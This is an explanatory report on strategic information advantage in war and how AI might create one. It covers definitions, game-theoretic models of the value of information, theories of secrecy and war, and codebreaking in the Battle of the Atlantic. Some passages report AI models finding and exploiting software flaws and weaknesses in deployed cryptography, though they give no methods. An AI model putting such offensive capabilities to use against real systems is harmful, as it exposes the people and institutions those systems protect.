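# Strategic information advantage from AI and countermeasures against it: historical and theoretical cases

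## What an information advantage is

One side in a conflict has an information advantage when it has accurate knowledge that its opponent lacks, or does not know the other side has obtained, early enough to act on it. Armies and governments have gained such knowledge from spies, captured papers, broken codes, radar, aerial photographs and microphones on the sea floor. It has helped decide battles, but some commanders who had it were unable to act on it, and others lost it overnight when an opponent changed a code or a plan.

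AI has revived discussion of information advantage. Strategists ask whether a country with much better AI than its rivals could find every tank and ship in a theatre of war, locate an opponent's nuclear weapons precisely enough to destroy them, or keep a private stock of flaws in everyone else's software. Answering these questions requires a fairly strict definition of information advantage, because people use the phrase loosely for almost any kind of cleverness in war.

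The phrase "does not know it has lost" covers a very common case in intelligence work. A general whose orders the enemy is reading still knows the orders but does not know that they are no longer private.

### Four conditions

Suppose a general must defend a river with two bridges, north and south, but has only enough troops to defend one. The enemy will attack at dawn. The evening before, a patrol captures a courier's bag containing the attack order, which names the north bridge. The enemy believes the bag sank in the river. The general marches the troops north overnight and stops the attack. The order helps because it is accurate, exclusive, early enough and usable, and the general would lose the advantage if any one of these conditions failed.

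An information advantage depends first on accuracy. If the clerk who copied the order wrote "north" instead of "south", the general would confidently defend the wrong bridge. That is worse than having no order, because a coin toss would have given an even chance of choosing the right bridge. But the information need not be perfectly accurate, because a source that is right four times in five is still better than a coin toss.

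Now suppose the order is correct, but the courier escapes and reports the loss of the bag, so the enemy switches to the south bridge. The general's document is genuine and was read in time, but it is now worthless. Exclusivity depends on what the opponent believes, which the holder of the secret usually cannot observe.

Information must arrive early enough for the response, which can mean long before the event. Suppose headquarters has a message about what the enemy will do at dawn, but nobody there reads the enemy's language. A translator who arrives at noon is too late. One who arrives an hour before dawn is almost as unhelpful, because the troops need the whole night to march.

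Usability is the condition people most easily forget. Suppose the general has the correct order, in secret, by early evening, but a flood has cut the road between the bridges. The general knows where the attack will come but cannot move troops to meet it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made a similar point about military AI to Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, who report it in *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI. He compared armed forces that cannot absorb the technology to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

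### What falls outside the definition

Better weapons are a different thing. A longer-ranged gun helps its owner even against an opponent who has read the manual.

Better judgement about shared facts is harder to distinguish from an information advantage. Two chess players see the same board, and the stronger one wins by seeing further ahead. Pruet and colleagues describe a military version, in which a side that can plan more moves ahead sets traps that its opponent cannot recognise until too late. A rough test is how much of the advantage remains once the opponent learns of it. The stronger chess player would lose little, while the general with the captured order would lose nearly everything. Most countermeasures against an information advantage exploit this fragility.

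Surprise is an effect on the opponent, and an army can achieve it without any special knowledge, for instance by attacking in weather that everyone thought made an attack impossible. An information advantage does not always produce surprise. In the Second World War, Allied convoys used decoded German messages to steer around waiting submarines, and the submarine crews saw no ships.

A secret is an information advantage only so far as its holder can use it against a particular opponent. Pruet and colleagues recall that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, a way for strangers to exchange secret messages, and kept it private for years before others published it. Keeping the discovery secret did not by itself give Britain an information advantage.

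### Two hard cases

If two sides are secretly reading each other's messages, the definition implies that both have an information advantage, because each has accurate, exclusive and timely knowledge of the other's plans. This is possible because an advantage applies to particular pieces of knowledge, so neither side need be ahead overall.

The two advantages also reduce each other. At the river, the general reads that the attack will come in the north and orders the troops there. The enemy reads that order and shifts the attack south. By midnight the general's information is wrong, and the troops are in the wrong place unless the general reads the second enemy order in time to turn them around. The gain goes to whichever side can read, decide and move last. Both sides also run the risk that the other may find its own orders quoted in the messages it reads, and so learn that it has a leak.

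In the other case, both sides hold the same data but only one can analyse it in time. For example, two countries might buy the same 40,000 commercial satellite photographs, one of which shows a missile launcher under trees. One country's software finds the launcher in ten minutes. The other country's analysts would need a week, and the launcher will move tomorrow. The first country has an information advantage because only it knows where the launcher is, even though both own the photograph.

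This blurs the line between information and judgement, since finding a launcher in photographs and finding the best move on a chessboard both involve analysing shared data. The rough test still separates them fairly well, because the launcher's crew would drive away if told that the enemy had found it.

The case matters because there is now more data than people can attend to. If the main constraint is how quickly a side can draw conclusions, it could gain an information advantage through better analysis alone, even if its spies and satellites are no better than its opponent's. This is the main reason to expect AI to create such an advantage.

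### Four routes from AI to an advantage

This report often refers to language models and AI agents. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write software. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps, using other programs and deciding what to do next with little or no human input.

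Governments already treat intelligence and targeting as uses of AI. The Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026) states that militaries have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and that AI lets analysts "rapidly make sense of immense datasets". The public document gives no cases or measurements, so it is better evidence of what officials believe than of how well the systems work.

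**Sifting and fusing sensor data.** The most familiar route to an information advantage is the satellite case on a larger scale. Software goes through more images, recordings and reports than people could, and combines data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of what is where, which is called sensor fusion. A radar return that could be a truck or a tank becomes easier to identify when a photograph and a radio signal come from the same spot. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), armed forces have used decision-support software since the 1970s, first hand-written decision trees and more recently systems that learn from data.

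The gain in time can be large. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes the Real Time Regional Gateway, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) deployed in Iraq in 2007 against roadside bombs. It combined intercepted communications with satellite images, material found in raids and reports from the ground. Processing this data inside Iraq cut the time intelligence took to reach soldiers from days or weeks to hours or even minutes. Much of that gain came from processing the data locally and combining the sources, well before today's language models existed.

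The contribution of language models is less certain. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes questioning the Copilot chatbot about its possible military uses. Its suggestions included analysing intelligence and combining several sources. Only after long questioning did its answers acknowledge that other software and human professionals handle real-time analysis best. A chatbot's account of its own uses is weak evidence, but it is plausible that specialised programs would process the sensor feeds and language models would process the reports.

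Surveillance also gives neither side an information advantage if both have it. The U.S. Intelligence Community expects drones, commercial imagery and AI together to make real-time surveillance available to many militaries.

**Predicting behaviour.** A side might also work out what its opponent will do without seeing or intercepting anything secret. Pruet and colleagues distinguish "social secrets", such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from "technological secrets", facts about the physical world that a clever enough person or machine could rediscover. They suggest that, in the extreme, AI could use unprotected information to infer roughly what was said in a closed-door discussion that nobody had leaked or bugged. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told them that enemies could find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations".

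An opponent cannot block forecasting by catching a spy or changing a code, but a forecast gives only a probability. Pruet and colleagues point to studies in which AI forecast world events about as accurately as experts did. Forecasting public events is easier than forecasting the decision of an adversary who is hiding it and may change it on purpose. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether AI can do the harder task.

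**Finding software flaws.** A zero-day flaw is a security weakness in software that its maker does not yet know about. Whoever finds one first has exclusive knowledge and can use it to get more by breaking into machines that run the software. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws in almost every program its researchers tried.

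**Breaking ciphers.** A cipher is a rule for scrambling a message so that only the intended reader can recover it. The rule is often public, but its users keep a key secret. The key, nowadays a long number, determines how the rule scrambles a particular message. In a symmetric cipher, the sender and receiver share one key. In public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes a key for scrambling messages and keeps secret a different one for unscrambling them. A decrypt is an enciphered message that someone other than the intended reader has turned back into readable text. To produce one, an outsider can steal the key, exploit a mistake in the software that applies the cipher, or find a weakness in the cipher's mathematics.

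In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model had found two mathematical attacks on cryptography. One was on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures (which prove who sent a message). The other improved on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, explained why the results were respectable but harmless. The main attack reduces the security of one version of HAWK from 128 bits to at most 108, which makes an attacker's work about a million times smaller but still impractical. The AES attack works against 7 rounds of scrambling, and the full version has 10. Aumasson thought the model's failure to find anything stronger was perhaps more significant.

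On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers, partly because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods. According to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, US agencies said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

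This is an incomplete advantage under the four conditions. The knowledge appears to be accurate, but it is only weakly exclusive because two companies already have it. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *New York Times* account in which Anthropic knew of the weakness by October and OpenAI replicated the finding in November. If the agencies are right about the threat, it is doubtful that the knowledge is usable.

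Timing is unusual because an adversary can collect information years before being able to read it. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. The data gives them no knowledge until they decrypt it, and much of it will be out of date by then. A ship's position in 2026 will be worthless in 2030, but a weapon's design or an agent's name may still be useful.

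### Analytic superiority

Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, and Goldman, a cyber strategist at the NSA, argue in the September 2026 *Joint Force Quarterly* that armed forces should compete for "analytic superiority", a broader concept than information advantage. They mean the advantage of being able to collect and process data, build models from it and put those models into working military systems, "while degrading or denying an adversary's ability to do the same".

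Part of this lies outside the definition used here. One of their examples is Ukrainian drone software that locks onto a target in the camera image, so the drone keeps flying at it after Russian jamming cuts the operator's radio link. The software makes the drone a better weapon but provides no new information, because the operator knew where the target was before the jamming started.

The clause about degrading the adversary is the more useful addition because an information advantage is a gap between what two sides know, and a side can widen it by making its opponent know less. In Grossman and Goldman's illustration, both sides use AI to write intelligence assessments. Blue builds the more powerful model, adds a new type of data and works faster. Red corrupts the data that Blue's model depends on, and plants means of attack in Blue's computer systems for use in wartime. Blue's assessments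 may then be wrong when they matter, even if it still has the better model.

Grossman and Goldman also claim that a side does not need the most advanced model, and that a "good enough" model in service beats a better one still in the laboratory. They list the usual reasons AI projects fail: poor data, inadequate computers, models that never leave the laboratory or are never built into the systems people use, and operators who are not trained to work with them. Only some of these relate to how advanced the model is. They add that smaller, specialised models have found some of the same software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos.

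The claim is persuasive for sifting and fusing data, where it restates the usability condition. It is weaker where success depends on crossing a threshold. Ciphers are the clearest example, because a model that comes close to finding a weakness yields no decrypts. The weaknesses disclosed in December came from testing models that the two companies had not yet released. Grossman and Goldman themselves write that it matters whether "your models outperform your adversary's", which is hard to reconcile with settling for models that are good enough.

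## What advance knowledge is worth in a contest

The value of a piece of information is the result its holder can expect with it minus the result expected without it. The general at the river would stop the attack half the time by tossing a coin to choose between the bridges. With a genuine captured order, the general would stop it every time, so the order is worth a gain of 50 percentage points in the chance of stopping the attack. A source that is right four times in five would raise that chance from 50% to 80%, a gain of 30 points.

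The second term is easy to forget. A general who wins after reading the enemy's orders will probably credit the whole victory to that intelligence, but he would have won half of such battles by luck alone.

### A convoy and five routes

Suppose a convoy can cross an ocean by any of five routes, and an enemy submarine group can cover only one. The convoy's commander picks a route at random. Whichever route the submarines cover, they have a 1/5 chance of meeting the convoy.

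Now an agent in the port reports the route to the submarines, and the report is right with probability *q*. If the submarines follow it, they meet the convoy with probability *q*, compared with 1/5 without the report. A report with *q* above 1/5 is therefore worth a *q* − 1/5 increase in the chance of a meeting. If the report is right 60% of the time, the increase is 0.4. If the convoy loses ten ships per meeting on average, the report raises its expected losses by four ships.

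For this decision, the agent with the higher *q* is the better source. But a navy uses the same intelligence for many decisions, and a source that is better for one may be worse for another. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source is at least as good as another for every decision. His answer was that source A is at least as good as source B when A's user can reproduce B by adding random errors to A's reports, because A's user can then always do what B's user does.

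The converse is that a source which is better for every decision must pass this test. In 1951 Blackwell could prove it only when there are two possible states of the world. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that the two standards agree, and the proof also covered sources with infinitely many possible reports.

Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and another 60% of the time, and that when either is wrong, the four wrong routes are equally likely. Replacing a third of the first agent's reports with a route drawn at random from all five would make the reports right 60% of the time (two-thirds of 80%, plus a third of 20%), exactly matching the second agent's. The first agent is therefore at least as useful as the second for any decision.

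Suppose a listening station is never wrong but can tell only whether the convoy took one of the two northern routes or one of the three southern ones. Submarines guided by the station still have to guess within the right group, and they meet the convoy 40% of the time, so the 80% agent is much more useful for directing them. If the same navy also has aircraft that can search either all the northern routes or all the southern ones, the station is more useful for directing those. With the station they search the correct side every time, and with the agent only 88% of the time. Neither source passes Blackwell's test against the other, so which is better depends on the decision. Many claims that one side has "better intelligence" likewise can't be assessed without naming the decision.

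Blackwell also proved that if A can imitate B, then A combined with a third source is at least as good as B combined with that source, provided the third source's errors are independent of A's and B's. This result is useful for sensor fusion, although the condition fails if one decoy can fool two sensors at once.

### When the opponent writes the report

Blackwell's user is a statistician studying something that does not try to mislead anyone, whereas a military opponent can react to being studied. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* identifies this as a main difference from ordinary decisions, because competitors are part of the environment and may change what they do when someone tries to learn about the rest of it.

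Suppose the convoy's side has caught the agent and now dictates the messages, each naming a route the convoy will not take. Submarines that trust the messages never meet the convoy, which is worse than the 1/5 chance they had with no agent.

However, a submarine commander who knows that every message is false can rule out the named route and guess among the other four, which raises the chance of a meeting from 1/5 to 1/4. To give nothing away, the convoy's side should send messages unrelated to the real route. These will be right one time in five by luck, and the submarines will do equally well whether they follow them or ignore them.

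In practice the convoy's side may control only some of the messages. If genuine messages are right 60% of the time and a share *f* of all messages are false, a reader who follows every message meets the convoy with probability 0.6 × (1 − *f*). When two-thirds of the messages are false, this probability falls to 1/5, the same as chance. If the share is higher, following every message is worse than chance, but a reader who knows the share can ignore the messages and do no worse than chance, so the harm comes from misjudging how reliable the source is.

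### When knowing more does harm

The convoy game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. In such a game, extra information cannot lower the result a player can expect, even if the opponent knows the player has it, as long as the player judges its reliability correctly.

To see why, consider the best result the player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. New information lets the player make plans that depend on it, and the player can still ignore it, so the guaranteed result cannot get worse. When both sides can choose at random, good play by both produces exactly this result, because the opponent wants to push the player as low as possible and cannot push the player below it.

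In other games, the opponent tries to improve its own result rather than damage the player's, so a player's new information can change what the opponent finds profitable. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) give the example of games with a first-mover advantage, in which seeing the first mover's choice hurts the second mover.

In a hypothetical contest, two countries, Blue and Red, must each decide whether to land troops on a disputed island or hold back. Higher numbers are better.

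| | Red holds back | Red lands |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue holds back** | Blue 3, Red 3 | Blue 1, Red 4 |
| **Blue lands** | Blue 4, Red 1 | Blue 0, Red 0 |

If neither side can see the other's choice, and nothing singles out one of them to give way, the natural result is for each to land half the time. Each then expects a payoff of 2, and neither can do better by landing more or less often.

Blue now gets a spy who reports Red's choice before Blue has to move. If Red doesn't know about the spy, it still lands half the time. Blue lands when Red holds back (scoring 4), holds back when Red lands (scoring 1), and averages 2.5. If Red knows about the spy, it always lands, because it can be confident that Blue will see the landing and prefer 1 to 0. Compared with having no spy, Blue gains 0.5 while the spy is secret and loses 1 once Red finds out. Blue could promise to ignore the spy, but Red would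 have little reason to believe it.

Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, studied how much power such information gives to an outsider. Their "maven" knows something relevant to a game without being one of its players. They defined the set of outcomes that the maven could make the game's only equilibrium by passing information on, and derived the value of the maven's information from that set. (An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by departing alone.)

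A third country with a satellite over the island would be in a similar position. Blue would pay up to 0.5 for secret reports on Red. Red would pay even more, up to 2, for the third country to announce that it will show Blue everything Red does, because this would raise Red's expected result from 2 to 4.

Information can also be valuable to each member of a group but worthless to the group as a whole. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) models a community whose members can trade goods but cannot change how much there will be to trade. In this model, the community should pay nothing for everyone to learn in advance which of several possible futures will occur. One person who learned this first could profit by trading on it, but only at the others' expense.

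A public forecast can even do harm. Suppose a flood will destroy the crop of one of two farmers, with equal odds, and the other will harvest 100 sacks. If they sign an agreement to share the harvest, each is sure of 50. But if a reliable forecast will arrive before they sign, the lucky farmer will have no reason to agree. Each then faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none instead of a certain 50, so both would prefer to have no forecast.

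More information does not hurt a player when the players' interests coincide closely enough. *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1999) examines games in which, given the fuller information, a single outcome is best for everyone. In those games no player does better with less information. Information is therefore harmful in situations where the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Most international crises are like this, since the two sides want different settlements but would both suffer in a war.

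### How secrets can cause wars

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) begins with that shared interest in avoiding a fight. For example, two states dispute $100, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum in a war that would cost each side $20. War is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as shares of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

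This result depends on three assumptions: both states accept that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently; their leaders are not risk-seeking; and the states can divide the thing in dispute, or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon considers all three fairly undemanding. If he is right, the puzzle is why states ever fail to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

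Fearon next assumes that states know things about themselves that their opponents do not. If each side feels certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, he argues that two fully rational states with the same evidence would reach the same estimate, so a disagreement like this requires private information.

A state may also have private information about how much it minds fighting. To extend the example, suppose both sides agree the odds are even, but A does not know whether war would cost B $10 or $45 and thinks the two equally likely. A could demand $60, which B would accept either way, or $95, which B would accept only if its costs were high. The higher demand would get A $95 half the time and a war worth $30 the other half, for an average of $62.50. That is slightly more than $60, so a rational A demands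 $95, and half the time there is a war that neither side would have chosen with full information.

The third premise is that B has a reason to lie if A asks about its costs. Whatever its real costs, B gets a better offer by claiming that they are low, so A learns nothing from the answer. In July 1914 Russia warned that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The warnings had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia would want to sound determined in any case. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

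B can make its claim believable by doing something that a less determined state would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising its army. But such actions themselves create a real risk of war. Fearon concludes that rational leaders may fight even when there is a settlement they would both prefer, because they have no safe way to find it.

### Hidden strength

States also have reasons to hide their strength, and Fearon's main example is a case of information advantage. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in Northeast Asia and knew how far its own army had improved. According to Fearon, the Japanese government would have accepted a compromise, but Russia saw no need to offer one. Japan could not persuade Russia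 that the odds were closer, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about troop quality, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

The Russian misjudgement may have come partly from contempt for the Japanese army, which is not a rational cause of war in Fearon's sense. He quotes a historian who thought Japanese secrecy might have encouraged it.

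Fearon wrote that nobody had yet worked out the theory of this kind of concealment, but his $100 example gives a rough idea. Suppose a secret raises A's real chance of winning from 50% to 95%. War is now worth $75 to A, but B still believes the odds are even and will concede at most $70, so they fight. In general, a settlement remains possible unless the secret adds more to its holder's chance of winning than the two sides' combined costs, which here equal 40 percentage points.

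If A could prove that it had the secret without losing it, B would expect only losses from a war and would give up the whole $100. But if the proof showed B how to fix the weakness, A would be back to an even chance.

Fearon's second explanation of war does not depend on secrets. A state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it will not demand more later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. The holder of a perishable secret is arguably also a declining power, since its position will worsen as soon as the opponent changes its codes.

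*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, since many states have secrets and reasons to lie, and most of them are at peace. On this view, the theory cannot explain why a particular crisis ended in war, because that is a matter of chance, like a coin toss. The theory also treats each state as a single rational actor. Fearon deliberately leaves aside leaders who gain from a war while their citizens suffer the losses, though he thinks such cases are very important in practice.

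### When states reveal what they can do

In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) examine what a state can gain from capabilities that depend on secrecy, which they call "clandestine". One example is a way of disabling the enemy's missiles through a software fault that the enemy could repair after learning of it.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes three options for a state with a secret capability. If the state keeps the capability hidden, it deters nobody. If the state announces it without proof, the opponent will probably not believe the claim. If the state demonstrates it, the opponent may believe the claim and then remove the weakness that the capability exploits. An advantage that disclosure would destroy is therefore hard to use as a threat.

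Most earlier scholars had concluded that states would almost always hide such capabilities. Green and Long argue that the choice depends on whether the state has other ways of doing the same job and how easily the opponent could respond. A state should be most willing to reveal a capability that it can replace and that the opponent would struggle to counter.

The United States did this in 1983, when it released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The intercepts were useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces would have found it expensive to change their procedures. By contrast, the United States never revealed an alleged programme called CANOPY WING, which East German intelligence sources described as a means of interfering with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The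 Soviet Union could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses that such a programme would have exploited.

Their main evidence comes from American efforts to track Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Long described the case in *International Security's Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities (2021)*, a podcast from the journal that published the article. In the 1960s, tracking gave the United States warning of Soviet preparations for a major war, which it could not easily get from other sources. American officials thought the Soviet Union could counter the tracking if it found out, and they kept it secret until a spy ring led by John Walker, a member of the US Navy, revealed it. The Soviet Union then built missiles with much longer ranges, so that its submarines could stay close to home, where its own forces could protect them.

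The United States took years to recover some of its ability to find Soviet submarines. By the 1980s it was more confident that the Soviet Union would have great trouble building quiet ones. Senior naval officers discussed American tracking openly, including before Congress. One former official said the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

The history fits the argument, but it covers one country in two periods, and much else changed between them. This makes it more useful for illustrating the two factors than for measuring their effects.

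Green and Long limit their claim to long peacetime rivalries. In a major war, a state will use the capabilities it has. In a crisis, revealing a capability may make the opponent back down, but the opponent can then fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. Disclosure is most useful when the state can make its gains last, for example by persuading a rival to give up an expensive programme.

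Green and Long's argument qualifies Fearon's more than it contradicts it. Fearon treats the harm from revealing military secrets as a reason for silence, while Green and Long ask how large that harm is in each case. Their answer assumes that a government can judge in advance how quickly its opponent will respond, which is itself a difficult intelligence problem. In *Correspondence*, a published exchange with Green and Long, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) also raise the risk of technological diffusion, in which knowledge of a capability spreads to others.

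A state can sometimes reveal an effect while hiding its cause. Green and Long's 2017 article describes how, in the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding it false details about how they worked. In 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting stealth aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, criticises the later article on this point, arguing that concealing and revealing are not strict alternatives. He adds that secrecy can keep crews from practising with a weapon under realistic conditions, so they will probably use it badly.

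Holmes also doubts that rivals correctly judge what they see. Late in the Cold War, Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns in full view on deck, while American ships kept their missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships therefore looked more powerful, even though the American technology was far superior.

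## What codebreaking changed in the Second World War

In the war in the Atlantic, German submarines, or U-boats, attacked the merchant ships that supplied Britain. The British could read the U-boats' radio messages in some months but not in others, so historians can roughly compare how the campaign went with and without this intelligence. Such comparisons are seldom possible. The campaign is a rough natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher switch a cause on and off.

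The Germans enciphered these messages with Enigma, a machine whose rotors replaced each letter with another according to settings that changed daily. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, had to work out the new settings each day. The Allies used the name Ultra for intelligence from Enigma and the enemy's other important ciphers.

Bletchley began reading the German navy's Enigma messages regularly in June 1941, after British sailors had captured cipher material from a U-boat and several smaller vessels. In February 1942 the Germans gave the Atlantic U-boats a new cipher, for a machine with four rotors instead of three, and Bletchley could not read it for ten months, a period historians call the blackout. Bletchley solved the new cipher in December 1942 and read it, with interruptions, until the end of the war.

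### Steering convoys around U-boats

Many merchant ships crossed the North Atlantic in convoys, groups that sailed together with warships to protect them. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, knew roughly which routes the convoys used but seldom knew exactly where one was. He therefore spread U-boats in a line across a likely route. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* (1953), a US Navy study, estimated that ten boats spaced 15 miles apart could search a convoy's probable area in about two days in good weather. The first boat to sight the convoy followed it and signalled every hour so the others could gather and attack together.

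This method needed a great deal of radio traffic. *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and colleagues, 1977), a set of papers by two wartime intelligence officers and a German naval historian, describes the usual sequence. A U-boat reported by radio when it had reached the open sea. Headquarters in France replied with a point to steer for and, a day or two later, ordered the boat to join a particular line.

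The Allies used these messages for evasive routeing, moving a convoy out of the U-boats' way before they saw it. Listening stations around the Atlantic took down the enciphered signals and sent them to Bletchley. Once the codebreakers had found the day's settings, Bletchley translated the messages and passed them to the Admiralty, the British navy's headquarters in London. The Admiralty's Submarine Tracking Room plotted the U-boats, and naval staff compared their positions with the convoys' planned routes. If a line of U-boats lay ahead of a convoy, the Admiralty or the US Navy radioed the convoy a new course, after checking that this would not put it in another convoy's path.

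From November 1941 the Germans also disguised the map references inside their messages. Even after a message was decrypted, the Tracking Room sometimes needed days to decide which of several plausible positions was correct.

Convoy SC 48, which left Nova Scotia for Liverpool on 5 October 1941, shows how well using decrypted signals to steer convoys away from U-boats could work and how it could fail. On 6 October Dönitz's headquarters ordered several U-boats to a point southeast of Greenland. Bletchley read the signal on the night of 8 October. The point was on the convoy's route, so the Admiralty recommended a course further south. The US Navy, which was already helping to protect convoys before the United States entered the war, gave the order. On the morning of 12 October Bletchley read new orders that extended the U-boats' line southwards. According to *Enigma* (Oehlen, 2025), Bletchley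 informed the Admiralty at 10:40, the Admiralty advised Washington at 11:10, and the convoy had its instructions to turn by 13:15.

Three days later U-553 met the convoy by chance while on its way to a new patrol line that headquarters had ordered a few hours earlier. Bletchley decrypted the instructions 26 hours too late. U-553 called in other boats, and they sank nine ships. Allied listeners recognised U-553's signals by their opening letters and took bearings on them. This let the Admiralty send more warships without waiting for a decrypt, but the convoy could no longer escape unseen.

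Beesly, a former deputy head of the Tracking Room, thought intelligence more than 48 hours old was usually useful only as background, because by then Dönitz had often moved the U-boat patrol line.

### Shipping losses with and without decrypts

The best-known figures come from Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley during the war and later wrote the official history of British intelligence. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) reports that U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month from March to June 1941. In the second half of the year, when Bletchley was reading their messages, they sank about 120,000 tons a month. Hinsley cites a calculation that evasive routeing saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships.

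The fall in monthly losses accounts for just under a million tons of this over six months. The rest is an allowance for the growing number of U-boats at sea, which would presumably have sunk more ships than before. The total is rough. In a talk given the following year under the same title, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1993) assigned the same saving to the last four months of 1941 alone. That would mean 375,000 tons a month, considerably more than the U-boats had been sinking in the spring.

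Evasive routeing was only part of the reason for the fall, because Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, from the Atlantic to the Mediterranean during these months. Hinsley credits Ultra with this move too, because decrypts had helped the British sink so many supply ships in the Mediterranean that Germany had to respond. Oehlen, who counts ships rather than tons, finds little change in monthly losses around the time Bletchley first broke the cipher, and suggests that the Allies were still learning how to use the decrypts.

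The share of convoys that the U-boats found is a better measure of how well evasive routeing worked. The German historian Rohwer, a colleague of Beesly, calculated this share for the North Atlantic.

| Period | Allied reading of U-boat messages | Convoys found by U-boats |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 1941 | Immediate | 4% |
| September–December 1941 | Short delays | 18% |
| July–December 1942 | None | 34% |
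| January 1943 | Often immediate | 20% |

In the second half of 1942 there were on average 24 U-boats on the convoy routes, only a few more than a year earlier, so the number of boats cannot explain why they found nearly twice as large a share of convoys as in late 1941. In January 1943 there were about 40 boats, but they found a smaller share. If the share had risen in proportion to the number of boats, it would have been 57%. That estimate is too simple, since two boats in the same line may find the same convoy, but it suggests that the return of decrypts made a large difference. Bad weather probably helped the convoys too, as the Operations Evaluation Group noted that snow, fog and heavy seas hid several of them from U-boats that were in the right place.

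Another weakness of the comparison is that the Germans owed part of their success in autumn 1942 to their own codebreakers, who were reading many Allied convoy orders that year.

### The U-boats off the American coast

Total shipping losses are a poor guide to the effect of the Ultra blackout. The Allies lost 129 ships in June 1942, 136 in July and 117 in August, among the worst months of the war (Keegan, 2007, *The Battle of the Atlantic*). For the first half of the year, however, most of the Atlantic U-boats were off the American coast, attacking ships that sailed alone because the United States had not yet organised convoys there. These U-boats hunted independently and needed few orders by radio, so Bletchley would have had little to read even if it had been reading their cipher, and there were few convoys to reroute.

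The British had learned of this campaign before it began and warned Washington. The US Navy made little use of the warning because it had no intelligence centre like the Admiralty's to turn such reports into orders. Russell (1980), in *Ultra and the Campaign Against the U-boats in World War II*, adds that the Navy was desperately short of escort ships. The fairest test of the blackout therefore starts in July 1942, when the U-boats began returning to the convoy routes.

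Even then the Allies had other sources. They could still read the cipher used by the small warships that escorted U-boats in and out of port, and the one used by new crews training in the Baltic. From these they knew how many boats were at sea and how fast the fleet was growing, but not where the boats went. They also had aerial photographs, sightings and direction finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal from several places. The rise to 34% therefore measures the effect of losing one very good source while keeping the others.

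Finding a convoy did not always lead to a battle. In the second half of 1942, 14% of the convoys were attacked by more than two U-boats, and most of the others that U-boats found got away. Rohwer gives much of the credit to direction finders on the escort ships. When the first U-boat signalled that it had found a convoy, the escorts could chase it off before the others arrived. He considers direction finding more important than radar in most convoy operations of the time.

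### March 1943 and the defeat of the U-boats

The average number of U-boats operating around the North Atlantic convoy routes rose from 35 in December 1942 to 70 in March 1943. In the first twenty days of March they sank 40 of the 202 ships in four eastbound convoys. Hinsley attributes these losses to there now being too many U-boats to steer around, which made evasive routeing impossible.

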